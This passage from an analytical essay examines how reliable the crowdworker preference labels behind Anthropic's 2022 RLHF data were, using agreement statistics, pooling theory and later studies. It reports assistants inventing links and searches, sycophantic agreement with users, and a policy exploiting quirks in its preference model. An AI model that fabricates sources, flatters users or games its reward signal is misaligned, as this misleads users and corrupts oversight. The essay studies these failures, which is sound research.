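Some of the matches were also luck. Cohen's kappa, which Nvidia's researchers used on their own data, allows for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$. If A and B are equally common answers, chance agreement is 50%, and

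$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.63-0.5}{1-0.5} = 0.26$$

On this assumption, the researchers and workers were about a quarter of the way from coin-tossing to perfect agreement.

This still doesn't show how often the workers were right. Suppose every comparison has one correct answer, and researchers and workers each find it with probability $p$, independently of each other. They match when both are right or both are wrong:

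$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.63$$

The solution is a $p$ of about 75%. Both sides would be right on 57% of comparisons and both wrong on 6%. This is only an illustration, and nothing in the data shows that the two sides were equally good. Other combinations produce the same 63%:

| If researchers are right | Workers are right |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 63% of the time |
| 90% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 83% |

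It's also possible that hardly anyone was wrong. Suppose one reply was clearly better in 26% of the pairs and everyone saw it, while in the other 74% the replies were so close that people picked at random. Researchers and workers would agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the close ones, which again comes to 63%. Anthropic's filter removed pairs on which the worker expressed the weakest preference, but it couldn't remove pairs on which the worker chose arbitrarily and still reported a firm preference.

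Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such labels are a general problem for RLHF. They describe a range from stable preferences, which a label captures well, to weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to answers with no preference behind them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public data are noisy. The same doubt applies to that estimate, since a label can look like noise when the two replies are equally good.

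The worker also sometimes knew more than the researcher. A worker asking for a toast for their sister's wedding, for example, would know which jokes she would hate. But on a question of fact, a researcher who took the time to search would probably be the better judge.

### Golden labels and peer review

Bai and colleagues describe the usual way to check labels. Researchers carefully settle the answers to a small set of tasks, known as golden labels, and mix these tasks into everyone's work. They also give some tasks to several workers, then grade workers on how well their answers match the golden labels and each other's.

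This works best when everyone can answer the same questions. In Anthropic's chats, workers wrote their own messages, so they didn't face the same comparisons. Inserting a ready-made comparison would have interrupted the chat and tested whether the worker could judge a reply to someone else's request.

Golden labels also need right answers, which is a problem when researchers want to learn what people like. If researchers mark workers down for preferring a warm reply to a brisk one, workers will soon start choosing brisk replies, and the dataset will record the researchers' preferences instead of the workers' own.

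These are good reasons not to build the whole collection around golden labels, but they don't rule out a separate test. Bai and colleagues had their own answers to 320 comparisons. They could have sent the same 320 to every select worker, and the average select worker on Mechanical Turk could have finished them in under two weeks at the usual pace. That would have been enough to spot anyone who was guessing. They couldn't grade individuals from the check they did run, because 320 comparisons spread evenly over 30 people is only about 11 each.

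The researchers tried having workers review each other's conversations. Reviewers gave their own rating for each pair of replies and rated the conversation as a whole. The researchers found that agreement between the reviewer and the conversation's author was a poor guide to the quality of the author's work.

The main problem with ranking workers by agreement was that some conversations are harder to judge than others. If a worker asks how to spell common words and one reply is usually wrong, reviewers will nearly always agree with the worker's choices. If another worker asks whether to move their father into a care home and gets two thoughtful replies, sensible people will differ over which is better. Anthropic wanted more conversations like the second, but the ranking would have favoured workers who had the first kind. Bai and colleagues saw that workers who often discussed difficult topics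 tended to get lower agreement scores.

The models changed as well. Better models often produce two good replies, which are harder to choose between, so a worker's score could fall even if they were as careful as before. The preference models had a similar problem, and their accuracy dropped when both replies scored highly. (Part of that drop is almost automatic, since two high-scoring replies also tend to have similar scores.)

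The researchers could have reduced these problems by giving several reviewers the same conversations and comparing the reviewers, since the topic and model would then be the same for everyone. They considered grading workers on their reviewing, but as described earlier, the results didn't match their own spot-checks of those workers' conversations.

Bai and colleagues point out that they achieved their results "without sophisticated data quality controls". The point is fair but limited, because they judged the finished assistant's helpfulness largely by asking crowdworkers which replies they preferred, and people who overlook a fault when labelling will probably overlook it again when testing.

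### Rereading the red-team attacks

Ganguli and colleagues ran a more formal study of agreement on the red-team task. They randomly sampled 500 attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model and 500 on the RLHF model of the same size. Three reviewers from Upwork read each transcript and rated the attack's success on the same 0-to-4 scale that the attackers had used to rate their own attacks.

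The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but works for more than two people:

| Whose ratings | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| The attacker and three reviewers | Yes or no | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Yes or no | 0.55 |

For the yes-or-no version, the researchers counted a rating of 3 or 4 as a success. Kappa was bound to understate agreement on the full scale, because it treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, just like a 0 and a 4. If four people rate an attack 3, 3, 4 and 4, only two of the six pairs of raters agree on the full scale, while all six agree on the yes-or-no version.

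Attackers rated about 35% of attacks in the whole dataset as successful. If that share also held for these ratings, two people would agree about 55% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they actually agreed about 77% of the time. Agreement among the reviewers alone would be about 80%.

Ganguli and colleagues call the agreement "poor to fair", which is a little harsh for the yes-or-no results. Agreement was high enough for comparing groups of attacks, but too low to justify much trust in a single rating.

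Agreement rose modestly when the researchers left out the ratings of the attackers, who had a stake in the result and knew what they had been trying to do. But the reviewers could discuss examples on Slack, which may have made their ratings more similar without making them more accurate.

The preference model's harmlessness scores for these attacks tended to be lower when attackers reported more success, as they should be, but the scores varied widely among attacks with the same success rating.

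None of this directly tests the labels that trained the preference model. The reviewers judged whether a whole conversation had gone wrong, which is sometimes obvious, whereas a red-team label records which of two replies was more harmful. Choosing between two mild insults can be much harder than seeing that an attack has failed.

### One worker per comparison

Bai and colleagues hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would help to make up for their light checks on labels. The best-known argument for trusting a crowd is about majority voting. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are right is

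$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

Larger groups do better still, but only if each person is right more often than not:

| Each person is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |

Only one of Anthropic's workers labelled each pair, so workers never voted on a comparison. If the one worker had a 60% chance of being right, the label had the same chance, however many other people labelled other conversations.

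In OpenAI's summary project, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. That is roughly the gain one would expect if many of the mistakes were independent. For example, if labellers and researchers each chose correctly 83% of the time, a majority of three labellers would be correct 92% of the time and match a researcher 78% of the time.

Even so, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* usually relied on one label per comparison, because repeated labels would have taken time that labellers could spend on new comparisons. Anthropic faced the same trade-off, since three labels per pair would have cost about three times as much or left it with a third as many comparisons.

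In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) show theoretically that on a fixed budget, it's better to label many examples once than fewer examples several times, provided the workers are good enough. Their experiments were on image recognition.

Their method trains a model on the raw labels, then checks how often each worker disagrees with its predictions. These predictions substitute for second opinions, which nobody paid workers to give. A worker who answers at random will disagree with the model much more than one who is always right, so the method gives the random worker's labels less influence and trains the model again. The method needs many labels from each worker, which Anthropic had from its busiest ones.

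Anthropic gave every comparison equal weight, which may have done little harm. OpenAI's researchers found that excluding labellers with poor agreement didn't improve their preference model, although they had already screened and trained all their labellers. They also found that low-confidence labels were worth keeping, which suggests that Anthropic might have gained slightly by including its weakest preferences.

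Khetan and colleagues' result may not apply to chat. They assume that a worker's chance of giving a wrong label depends only on the correct answer, so that no example is more misleading than another. That is doubtful for conversations, where a confidently stated falsehood can fool almost everyone who doesn't look it up.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Anthropic combined the workers' judgments only when it trained its preference models. A preference model is trained on one label for each pair of replies, but its scores have to fit thousands of similar pairs at once.

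Suppose workers make 1,000 comparisons, each between a direct answer and a rambling one. They would all prefer the direct answer if they read carefully, but haste and stray clicks reverse 30% of the labels at random. The preference model that best fits these labels scores direct answers $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points, higher than rambling ones. The gap would be much larger without the mistakes, but RLHF still pushes the assistant towards direct answers.

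Suppose another 1,000 comparisons are between an honest "I don't know" and a plausible made-up answer, and 70% of the workers believe the made-up answer and choose it. The best-fitting scores again differ by 0.85 points, with the made-up answer ahead. The preference model gets labels that split 70–30 in both cases, and the labels don't show that the majority was right about the rambling and wrong about the made-up answer.

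Collecting more labels makes this worse in one respect, because it removes any doubt about which way the majority leans. The ranges below would contain about 95% of samples:

| Comparisons of this kind | Labels favouring the better reply, with random mistakes | Labels favouring the better reply, with a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61–79% | 21–39% |
| 1,000 | 67–73% | 27–33% |
| 10,000 | 69–71% | 29–31% |

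A prolific worker's habits can have a similar effect. About 20 people produced 80% of the early data, so it contained far fewer independent opinions than labels.

Working conditions can bias many people's judgements in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a person's state while labelling might distort their choices, and how that distortion might persist through training. Pay per task may have biased Mechanical Turk workers in a similar way, by making them all more likely to miss faults that take time to find.

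### Pooling different tastes

Expecting a crowd to find the right answer makes less sense when its members want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a preference model learns from people with conflicting tastes when it has no data on who made each choice. It cites Bai and colleagues as evidence that annotators disagree a great deal, although their 63% figure measures agreement between workers and researchers, not among workers.

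They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the standard training method ranks replies by Borda count, which is a reply's average chance of beating each alternative. Borda count can produce a different winner from a majority vote.

For example, suppose 60% of workers like a long answer best, then a medium one, then a short one. The other 40% like the medium answer best, then the short one, then the long one. The long answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The medium answer beats the long one only 40% of the time but always beats the short one, so its average is 70%. The preference model scores the medium answer highest, even though most workers prefer the long one.

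That may be a sensible compromise, since the medium answer is nobody's last choice. But pooling can hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and don't want to read about a grant for low-income students. RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

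The researchers' alternative is to have the model predict a range of possible scores for each reply. On Anthropic's combined data, this method identified cases where the helpfulness and red-team labels conflicted, even though the model wasn't told which task each comparison came from. A wide range can alert a developer to disagreement between people, but the method can't flag a made-up claim that fools nearly everyone, because their labels agree.

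### Signs of pooling in Anthropic's results

The largest preference model matched the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as would be expected if training had averaged out some careless choices. But in the earlier illustration, where researchers and workers were each right 75% of the time, a preference model that was always right would match the researchers 75% of the time. The real model matched them only slightly more than 63% of the time. The poor sample may explain the gap, or the model may have needed more data. The workers may also have shared some tastes or blind spots that the researchers didn't.

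Bai and colleagues got a more encouraging result on a set of comparisons that Anthropic had put together earlier to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their preference model picked the intended reply 86% of the time, while people in another team's test averaged 75%. The model had trained on material from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before it trained on the workers' labels, so its accuracy can't be credited to those labels alone. Its few confident mistakes were all failures of honesty, where a weakness shared among workers would be likely to show up.

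Another experiment separates the two kinds of error quite well. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then used one model to train an assistant and the other to check its progress. The two models' scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the assistant higher than the other did, which suggests the assistant had begun to exploit quirks in that model.

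The second preference model could expose those quirks because it was trained on different labels. But the labels in both halves came from the same pool of workers. If most of them liked confident, made-up answers, both models would reward the assistant for making things up, and their scores would keep rising together.

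## What kinds of reply the workers rewarded

Bai and colleagues report a few signs in the workers' choices that most of them liked confident, made-up answers. Other researchers have since searched the public data for features that winning replies share.

### Links that led nowhere

Workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work, though they only had to click a link to check it. Bai and colleagues remark that dead links are probably among the simplest lies to expose.

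The researchers don't say how often this happened, or how often the other reply was better. In an invented example, a worker asks how to fix a punctured bicycle tyre. Reply A gives five sensible steps and ends with a link to a video that doesn't exist, while reply B says to take the bike to a shop. Even a worker who clicked the link could reasonably choose A, because the five good steps help more than the bad link harms.

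But the preference model gets only the label. If replies with links tend to win because they are also more detailed, the model may learn to score links highly in themselves, and RLHF will then train the assistant to add them. Pairs of replies that differ only in the link would best correct this, but only the few pairs that Upwork workers edited could differ in that way.

The finished assistant shows a similar fault in one of the paper's sample conversations. A researcher was debugging Kubernetes, software for running programs across many computers, and pointed out that the official documentation contradicted the assistant's explanation. The assistant wrongly insisted that the documentation didn't describe the default behaviour, then offered to "dig up some documentation links", which it had no way of doing. The labels may not be the cause, since the model had learned from text on the internet,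 where people often offer each other links.

### A wrong answer about the Electoral College

Anthropic's earlier test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness consists of pairs of replies, each with an intended winner. The preference model chose the intended reply 86% of the time. People averaged 75%, a figure that comes from the developers of the Pathways language model. Since people disagreed with the intended answer a quarter of the time, the test partly measures agreement with Anthropic's researchers, and the preference model agreed with them more often than the average person did.

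The preference model was confidently wrong on three pairs. In each, the intended winner admitted ignorance and the other reply was thorough, sophisticated and misleading. In the worst case, a user asks how American presidential elections work. The intended winner apologises for not knowing and suggests Googling it. The other reply explains the Electoral College in three paragraphs:

| In the reply | In fact |
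|---|---|
| The assistant searched Google and found the answer on a government website | The assistant couldn't search the internet |
| A state has as many electors as it has members of the House | A state also gets two electors for its senators |
| There are 270 electors in total | There are 538 |
| A candidate needs at least 250 of them | A candidate needs 270 |
| In 48 states, the winner gets all the electors | Correct |
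| Washington, D.C. has three electors | Correct |

Bai and colleagues call these inaccuracies subtle. They are easy to miss because the reply uses the familiar number 270 in the wrong place and surrounds it with correct facts. But a worker who had read the instructions could have rejected the reply without noticing the errors, because of the claim about searching Google.

Whether the other reply deserved to win is less clear. It doesn't help someone who wants to understand the election, and Anthropic's instructions treated a bare refusal as second best. But it does no harm, while a user who trusted the long reply would learn the wrong total, the wrong threshold and a wrong explanation for gridlock in American politics.

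No worker judged this pair during the data collection. Researchers wrote both replies, and the preference model had trained only on replies written by models, so Bai and colleagues think the example may have been too different from its training data. The error raises concern about what the preference model learned to score highly, but it doesn't prove that workers would have made the same choice.

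### A comparison with professional writers

Bai and colleagues also hired writers on Upwork, separately from the crowdworkers, and chose them for their successful past work and good reviews. The writers saw some examples and composed near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers removed the last reply from each conversation and had their models write replacements. To avoid showing only the best replies, they generated 17 and used a preference model to find the median.

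Crowdworkers preferred replies from the model trained to be both helpful and harmless over the writers' replies 56% of the time (the paper's summary gives 57%), and replies from the model trained only to be helpful 51% of the time. In direct comparisons of helpfulness, though, workers liked the helpful-only model better. The researchers suspect that the order reversed because the writers' requests were unlike the workers' usual conversations. Whatever the reason, 56% and 51% are too close to an even split to mean much when the two models come out in the wrong order.

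The researchers were also cautious about the result, because they thought many of the writers' requests were "softball questions" and few resembled something a person would really need help with. They expected they could come up with many questions on which humans would do better.

Bai and colleagues' examples also show that good writers don't always write good answers. Asked about fracking, one writer admits to not knowing exactly how it works and then gives a questionable statistic about oil spills. The model's reply explains the process and the controversy, and the researchers think it may be the better answer.

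In another example, the model corrects a short text properly but then claims to have fixed a confusion between "shop" and "shoppe" that wasn't in the original. In a third, it makes small mistakes about the origin of the word "gaol" that most readers would need a reference book to catch. Bai and colleagues conclude that once errors are this subtle, human feedback no longer penalises them properly. They don't say which replies the workers chose in these examples, so the examples illustrate the danger but don't show how often workers rewarded such errors.

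### Agreeing with the user

The first large analysis of what the labels reward came from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, wanted to know whether people's choices teach models to be sycophantic, which roughly means telling users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 random comparisons from the helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or better written. They then fitted a formula that predicts the worker's choice:

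$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1+\alpha_2\phi_2+\dots)}}$$

Each $\phi$ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if neither does. Each $\alpha$ is the weight of that feature in workers' choices. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on 1,000 held-out comparisons, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

No single feature mattered very much. The strongest, with a weight of 0.24, raised a reply's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Two features of that strength would raise it to 62%, and three to 67%.

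Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply workers preferred, though an authoritative tone was a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a reply win. Workers seem to have liked both, so agreeing with the user would help a false reply, but its falseness would still count against it.

This feature is broad, however. If a worker says they hate mushrooms and asks for a pasta recipe, a recipe without mushrooms agrees better with their preferences, and choosing it is sensible. The researchers' question to GPT-4 about agreement covered this case as well as the case of a worker who believes that vaccines are dangerous and gets a reply that agrees.

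In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They found 18,060 cases in Anthropic's public data in which the user made a claim. An AI grader judged whether the claim was valid and placed each reply on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing. On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

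The preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of cases, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. When the two replies differed, then, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. The gap of 10.6 points between the first two figures varied with the kind of claim:

| The user's claim | Gap in favour of the more agreeable reply |
|---|---|
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | 15.1 points |
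| Valid, about facts | 14.5 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | 14.7 |
| Contested, about facts | 9.8 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | 3.4 |

Much of the workers' preference for agreement was therefore for replies that agreed with people who were right. The gap also shrank from 12.5 points when the stakes were low to 2.9 when they were high. The result for contested moral questions is more worrying, because a user who has fallen out with their sister, for example, may need to hear her side.

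The small gap for invalid moral claims may make the workers' choices look better than they were. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the data as choices of the more helpful reply, but the public release also includes red-team comparisons. If their sample contained any, the reversed labels would often have favoured replies that contradicted an offensive user, and the gap in the helpfulness task alone would be larger.

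### Hesitant replies usually lost

Both of those studies started with a list of features to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a program to find the features. They converted every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one reply's numbers from the other's in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network describes each difference using a few features from a short list, in this case about four out of 32. A language model then put each feature into words by reading pairs in which it was prominent.

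For Anthropic's data, 24 of the 32 descriptions passed a check against new examples, and 15 of those features predicted workers' choices after allowing for the length of the replies. These are some of the larger effects:

| Feature of the reply | Effect on its chance of winning | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone without profanity | +14 points | 11% |
| Ends with a generic question such as "Anything else?" | +8 | 9% |
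| Gives direct advice instead of asking for clarification | +7 | 24% |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
| Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |

An effect of −14 points means an uncertain or evasive reply wins about 43% of the time and loses 57% against a more direct one. The effect is moderate but applies to nearly a quarter of the data. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these labels could learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, when it should learn to give a helpful answer where one is possible. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) also reports a bias against uncertain language in data used for RLHF, and raises the concern that people rely too much on models that never sound unsure.

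The −14 figure combines two kinds of hesitant reply that should be treated differently. "I think it's the fuse, but check the switch first" is uncertain but useful, while "Sorry, I don't know much about cars" avoids answering. If most of the hesitant replies were like the second, workers were right to reject them.

The 14-point penalty for evasion also combines the two tasks, because Movva and colleagues analysed the helpfulness and red-team data together. Chehbouni and colleagues found that nearly half of the red-team replies marked as less harmful were confused or otherwise unhelpful. Workers therefore often preferred evasive replies in the red-team data, so the penalty for evasion in the helpfulness data is probably larger than 14 points. Mixing the tasks may also explain why another feature, apologising or refusing instead of giving a substantive answer, had an effect of only −3 points,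 since it could have helped in one task and hurt in the other.

These features leave most of the workers' behaviour unexplained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they predicted choices in Anthropic's data with a score of 0.587, while a preference model trained on the same data scored 0.789. The features achieved only 30% of the model's improvement over guessing, the lowest share among the five datasets for which the researchers plot this comparison. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about how workers treated factual errors.

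The formula fitted by Sharma and colleagues did much better, but it used judgments from GPT-4, which had read the whole conversation and assessed things like which reply was more relevant and informative. That is close to judging which reply is better, so it isn't surprising that these judgments predict the worker's choice, but they explain less about why the worker liked the reply.

### How much the loose instructions could explain

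Anthropic let workers follow their own judgment, but its written guidance was specific about links and invented facts, so that freedom is a poor explanation for why workers rewarded dead links. Those who did had either not read the guidance, not clicked the link, or decided that the rest of the reply made up for it. Time pressure could explain the first two. If it does, Upwork workers, who were paid by the hour, should have chosen replies with dead links less often than Mechanical Turk workers did, but Bai and colleagues don't break the finding down by marketplace.

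The preference for direct advice over clarifying questions is close to what Anthropic asked for. In its worked example about the new dog, Anthropic criticised a reply for asking for more details. The 7 points could come from workers following the instructions or from people disliking questions when they want an answer, and the labels can't distinguish the two.

The penalty for uncertainty is harder to reconcile with instructions that praised humility, but it could easily come from the models that wrote the replies. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can measure a preference only if the two replies differ in the relevant way. A worker can't reward a well-judged "probably" when choosing between a confident answer and a noncommittal one. The 2022 models may not have produced many good hesitant replies, in which case better instructions wouldn't have changed the labels much.

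Limited knowledge is another possible cause, and Sharma and colleagues tested it more directly. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

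These judges couldn't always tell which reply was true. They had not written the messages and had no beliefs of their own to defend, so vanity can't explain their mistakes. The test was harder than the 2022 workers' usual task, because the researchers had used a preference model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 attempts at each agreeable reply.

The preference model behind Claude 2, a later version of Anthropic's assistant, was trained partly on the 2022 labels. It rated the agreeable reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually rated the correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeable reply 45% of the time. The test's design accounts for some of this, since a similar preference model had selected the agreeable replies. Still, the results suggest that the labels rewarded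 explanation and that a true reply could lose because it was too brief.

The instructions most likely affected how workers judged agreement, because the published guidance for the helpfulness task includes little about when to contradict a user. But a comparison with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on replies from competing models, doesn't clearly show that the instructions were responsible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a slightly smaller overall gap there, at 8.6 points, but a much larger gap for invalid moral claims, at 23.4 points compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data. The people, topics and models also differed between the two datasets. Anthropic had kept workers whose conversations its researchers found sophisticated, and such people may be more willing to hear that they are wrong.

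The bias against uncertainty also appears in preference models newer than Anthropic's 2022 set-up. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the newer models it tested favoured a direct wrong answer over the same wrong answer expressed with uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the uncertain one. A bias this common probably doesn't depend on how one company briefed its workers, though developers do reuse each other's data.

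None of these studies varied Anthropic's instructions while keeping the workers, pay and replies the same. Nobody can repeat the original collection exactly now that Amazon has closed Mechanical Turk. But the pairs of replies are public, so researchers could still run the test suggested earlier by giving the full guidance to only half of a new group of workers and counting how often each half chose a reply with a dead link.

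## Collections that instructed workers differently

Nobody has tested how different instructions would have changed Anthropic's labels, but Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues ran such a test on a simpler task in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and asked them to mark 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

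The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and had detailed guidelines to consult. The third group made the same judgment but had only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Go by your own feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
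| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The percentages overstate how well the first and third groups agreed. Most of the labels fell on the same side, so the first group would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance. Its kappa of 0.20 is slightly below the rough figure of 0.26 for Anthropic's workers and researchers, who agreed only 63% of the time.

The detailed guidelines made a large difference, but the short definition made none. The first and third groups also tended to disagree about the same posts. People with little guidance apparently fall back on their own views, even when they are asked to apply a standard.

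### Two kinds of instructions

Röttger and colleagues call the detailed guidelines prescriptive because every worker must apply the same written belief. Under descriptive instructions, workers give their own beliefs, as they would in a survey. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive ones.

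A low agreement rate is a warning about quality in a prescriptive collection, but in a descriptive one it may only show that the question is subjective. If two people applying a content policy disagree about a post, one of them has made a mistake or the policy is unclear, and someone should fix it. If two people giving their own opinions disagree, they may have different opinions, which is what the researcher wanted to find out, or one of them may have clicked the wrong button, and it's hard to tell which happened.

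Prescriptive guidelines are hard to write and never cover everything, and if the wrong people write them, they can leave out minority views. Descriptive labels need a representative group of people, with dozens or even hundreds labeling each item, whereas Anthropic had one person per comparison.

Röttger and colleagues warn that failing to make this choice produces data in "an undesirable middle ground without a clear downstream use". Anthropic's helpfulness labels are a fairly good example. Workers had a written rule against rewarding invented air fares, but mostly followed their own taste on tone and length. This mixture is a problem because each label records only which reply won, so researchers can't separate the two kinds of judgment afterwards.

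### OpenAI's written standard

OpenAI's InstructGPT project relied much more on prescriptive instructions than Anthropic did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI tested candidates before they started work, whereas Anthropic let people start and then read their conversations.

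Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked replies by quality, and wrote their own replies to delicate requests. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own flags, 75% agreement with their own rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

OpenAI's contractors read a request, usually from a customer, and ranked four to nine replies to it, with ties allowed. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. They also rated each reply from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it. They didn't chat with the model, and because other people had written the requests, they sometimes had to guess what the requester wanted. Anthropic avoided this problem by having workers write their own messages.

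At first, OpenAI also asked the contractors whether a reply was "potentially harmful". The researchers replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether a reply contained violent content or denigrated a protected group, because answering it took too much speculation about how someone might use the reply. Anthropic's red-team workers had to answer the broad question at every turn.

OpenAI's instructions for its final tests define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples of each, and explain what to do when they conflict. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually come first, but workers should prefer a reply that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless if the stakes are low.

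Suppose someone asks for a packing list for a week in Lisbon. One reply is thorough but exaggerates how much it rains there, and the other is accurate but lists only three items. Under OpenAI's rule, workers would choose the thorough reply. If the request were about a child's medicine and the thorough reply slightly misstated the dose, they would choose the accurate one. Two of Anthropic's workers could easily have disagreed about the packing list without either breaking a rule.

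These priorities applied only to the tests. When the contractors labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first, because training a model to refuse requests involved difficult decisions that the researchers left for later. The researchers wrote down both priorities, so readers can see that the training and testing standards differed.

### What the screening and instructions achieved

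OpenAI screened the contractors who labelled its training data, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and that group agreed 77.3% of the time. The 72.6% is therefore poor evidence that screening helped, though the comparison doesn't prove that screening was useless, because the two groups may not have judged equally difficult replies.

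Another test better shows how much the contractors had in common. The researchers split them into five groups and trained preference models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in their training data and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

Geva and colleagues recommended this kind of check for datasets in which a few people do most of the work. The drop of about three points suggests that OpenAI's models mostly learned preferences the contractors shared, rather than one person's habits. But the contractors had all passed the same screening and worked for the same researchers, so a stranger's choices would probably be harder to predict.

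The instructions may also have made the finished model hedge more. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and mentioned the density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

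Anthropic also praised humility in the instructions for its helpfulness task. But Movva and colleagues found that uncertain or evasive replies lost somewhat more often than they won in its combined helpfulness and red-team data, even though the red-team labels often favoured evasion. OpenAI's contractors may have followed their instructions more closely, since OpenAI trained them and chose them partly for agreeing with its researchers. The two projects' replies also differed, so comparing the projects can't establish the cause.

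Written rules have limits even when people follow them. In its test instructions, OpenAI told contractors that a reply should correct a false premise, as in a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail. InstructGPT nevertheless offered several theories about why people need to eat socks after meditating. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of false premises in the training data, which would have given contractors few chances to reward a good correction.

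### Fourteen kinds of harm

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to make judgments of harm more systematic in *BeaverTails*. They took the opening questions from red-team conversations, many of them Anthropic's, and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write several answers to each. More than 70 crowdworkers with a college-level education then judged the answers in two stages.

Workers first checked each question and answer against 14 kinds of harm, including animal abuse, privacy violations and financial crime. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk of any kind on the list. Workers then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A clear recipe for methamphetamine, for example, would rank very high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness.

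Anthropic and the Peking University researchers both separated helpfulness from harm. Anthropic gave workers a separate task for each, while the Peking University researchers collected both judgments on the same answers, which shows directly where being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm.

They report how often workers agreed. The last column makes a rough allowance for chance, assuming that either answer was equally likely to win a comparison:

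| Judgment | Agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer safe? | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| Which answer is more helpful? | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| Which answer is more harmless? | 60.9% | 0.22 |

Workers agreed fairly well on whether an answer was safe, but much less on which of two answers was more harmless. Their 60.9% agreement on the more harmless answer is slightly below Anthropic's 63%, although Anthropic's figure measures agreement between workers and researchers and mostly involves different replies.

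This is surprising, because Ji and colleagues required workers to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, which should have settled many pairs. Some workers may have started from different safety labels. The rule also doesn't cover pairs in which both answers are safe or both are unsafe, and workers can't tell from a list of 14 harms which of two insults is worse. Better definitions might therefore have done little to make Anthropic's red-team comparisons more consistent.

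A simple safety label would still have been useful. As the example of the nasty note showed, an ordinary preference model can give two insults high scores as long as it scores the milder one higher. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, solve this problem by training a model on both the rankings and the safety labels. Its score, $c$, is higher for more harmful answers, and the loss for each pair is

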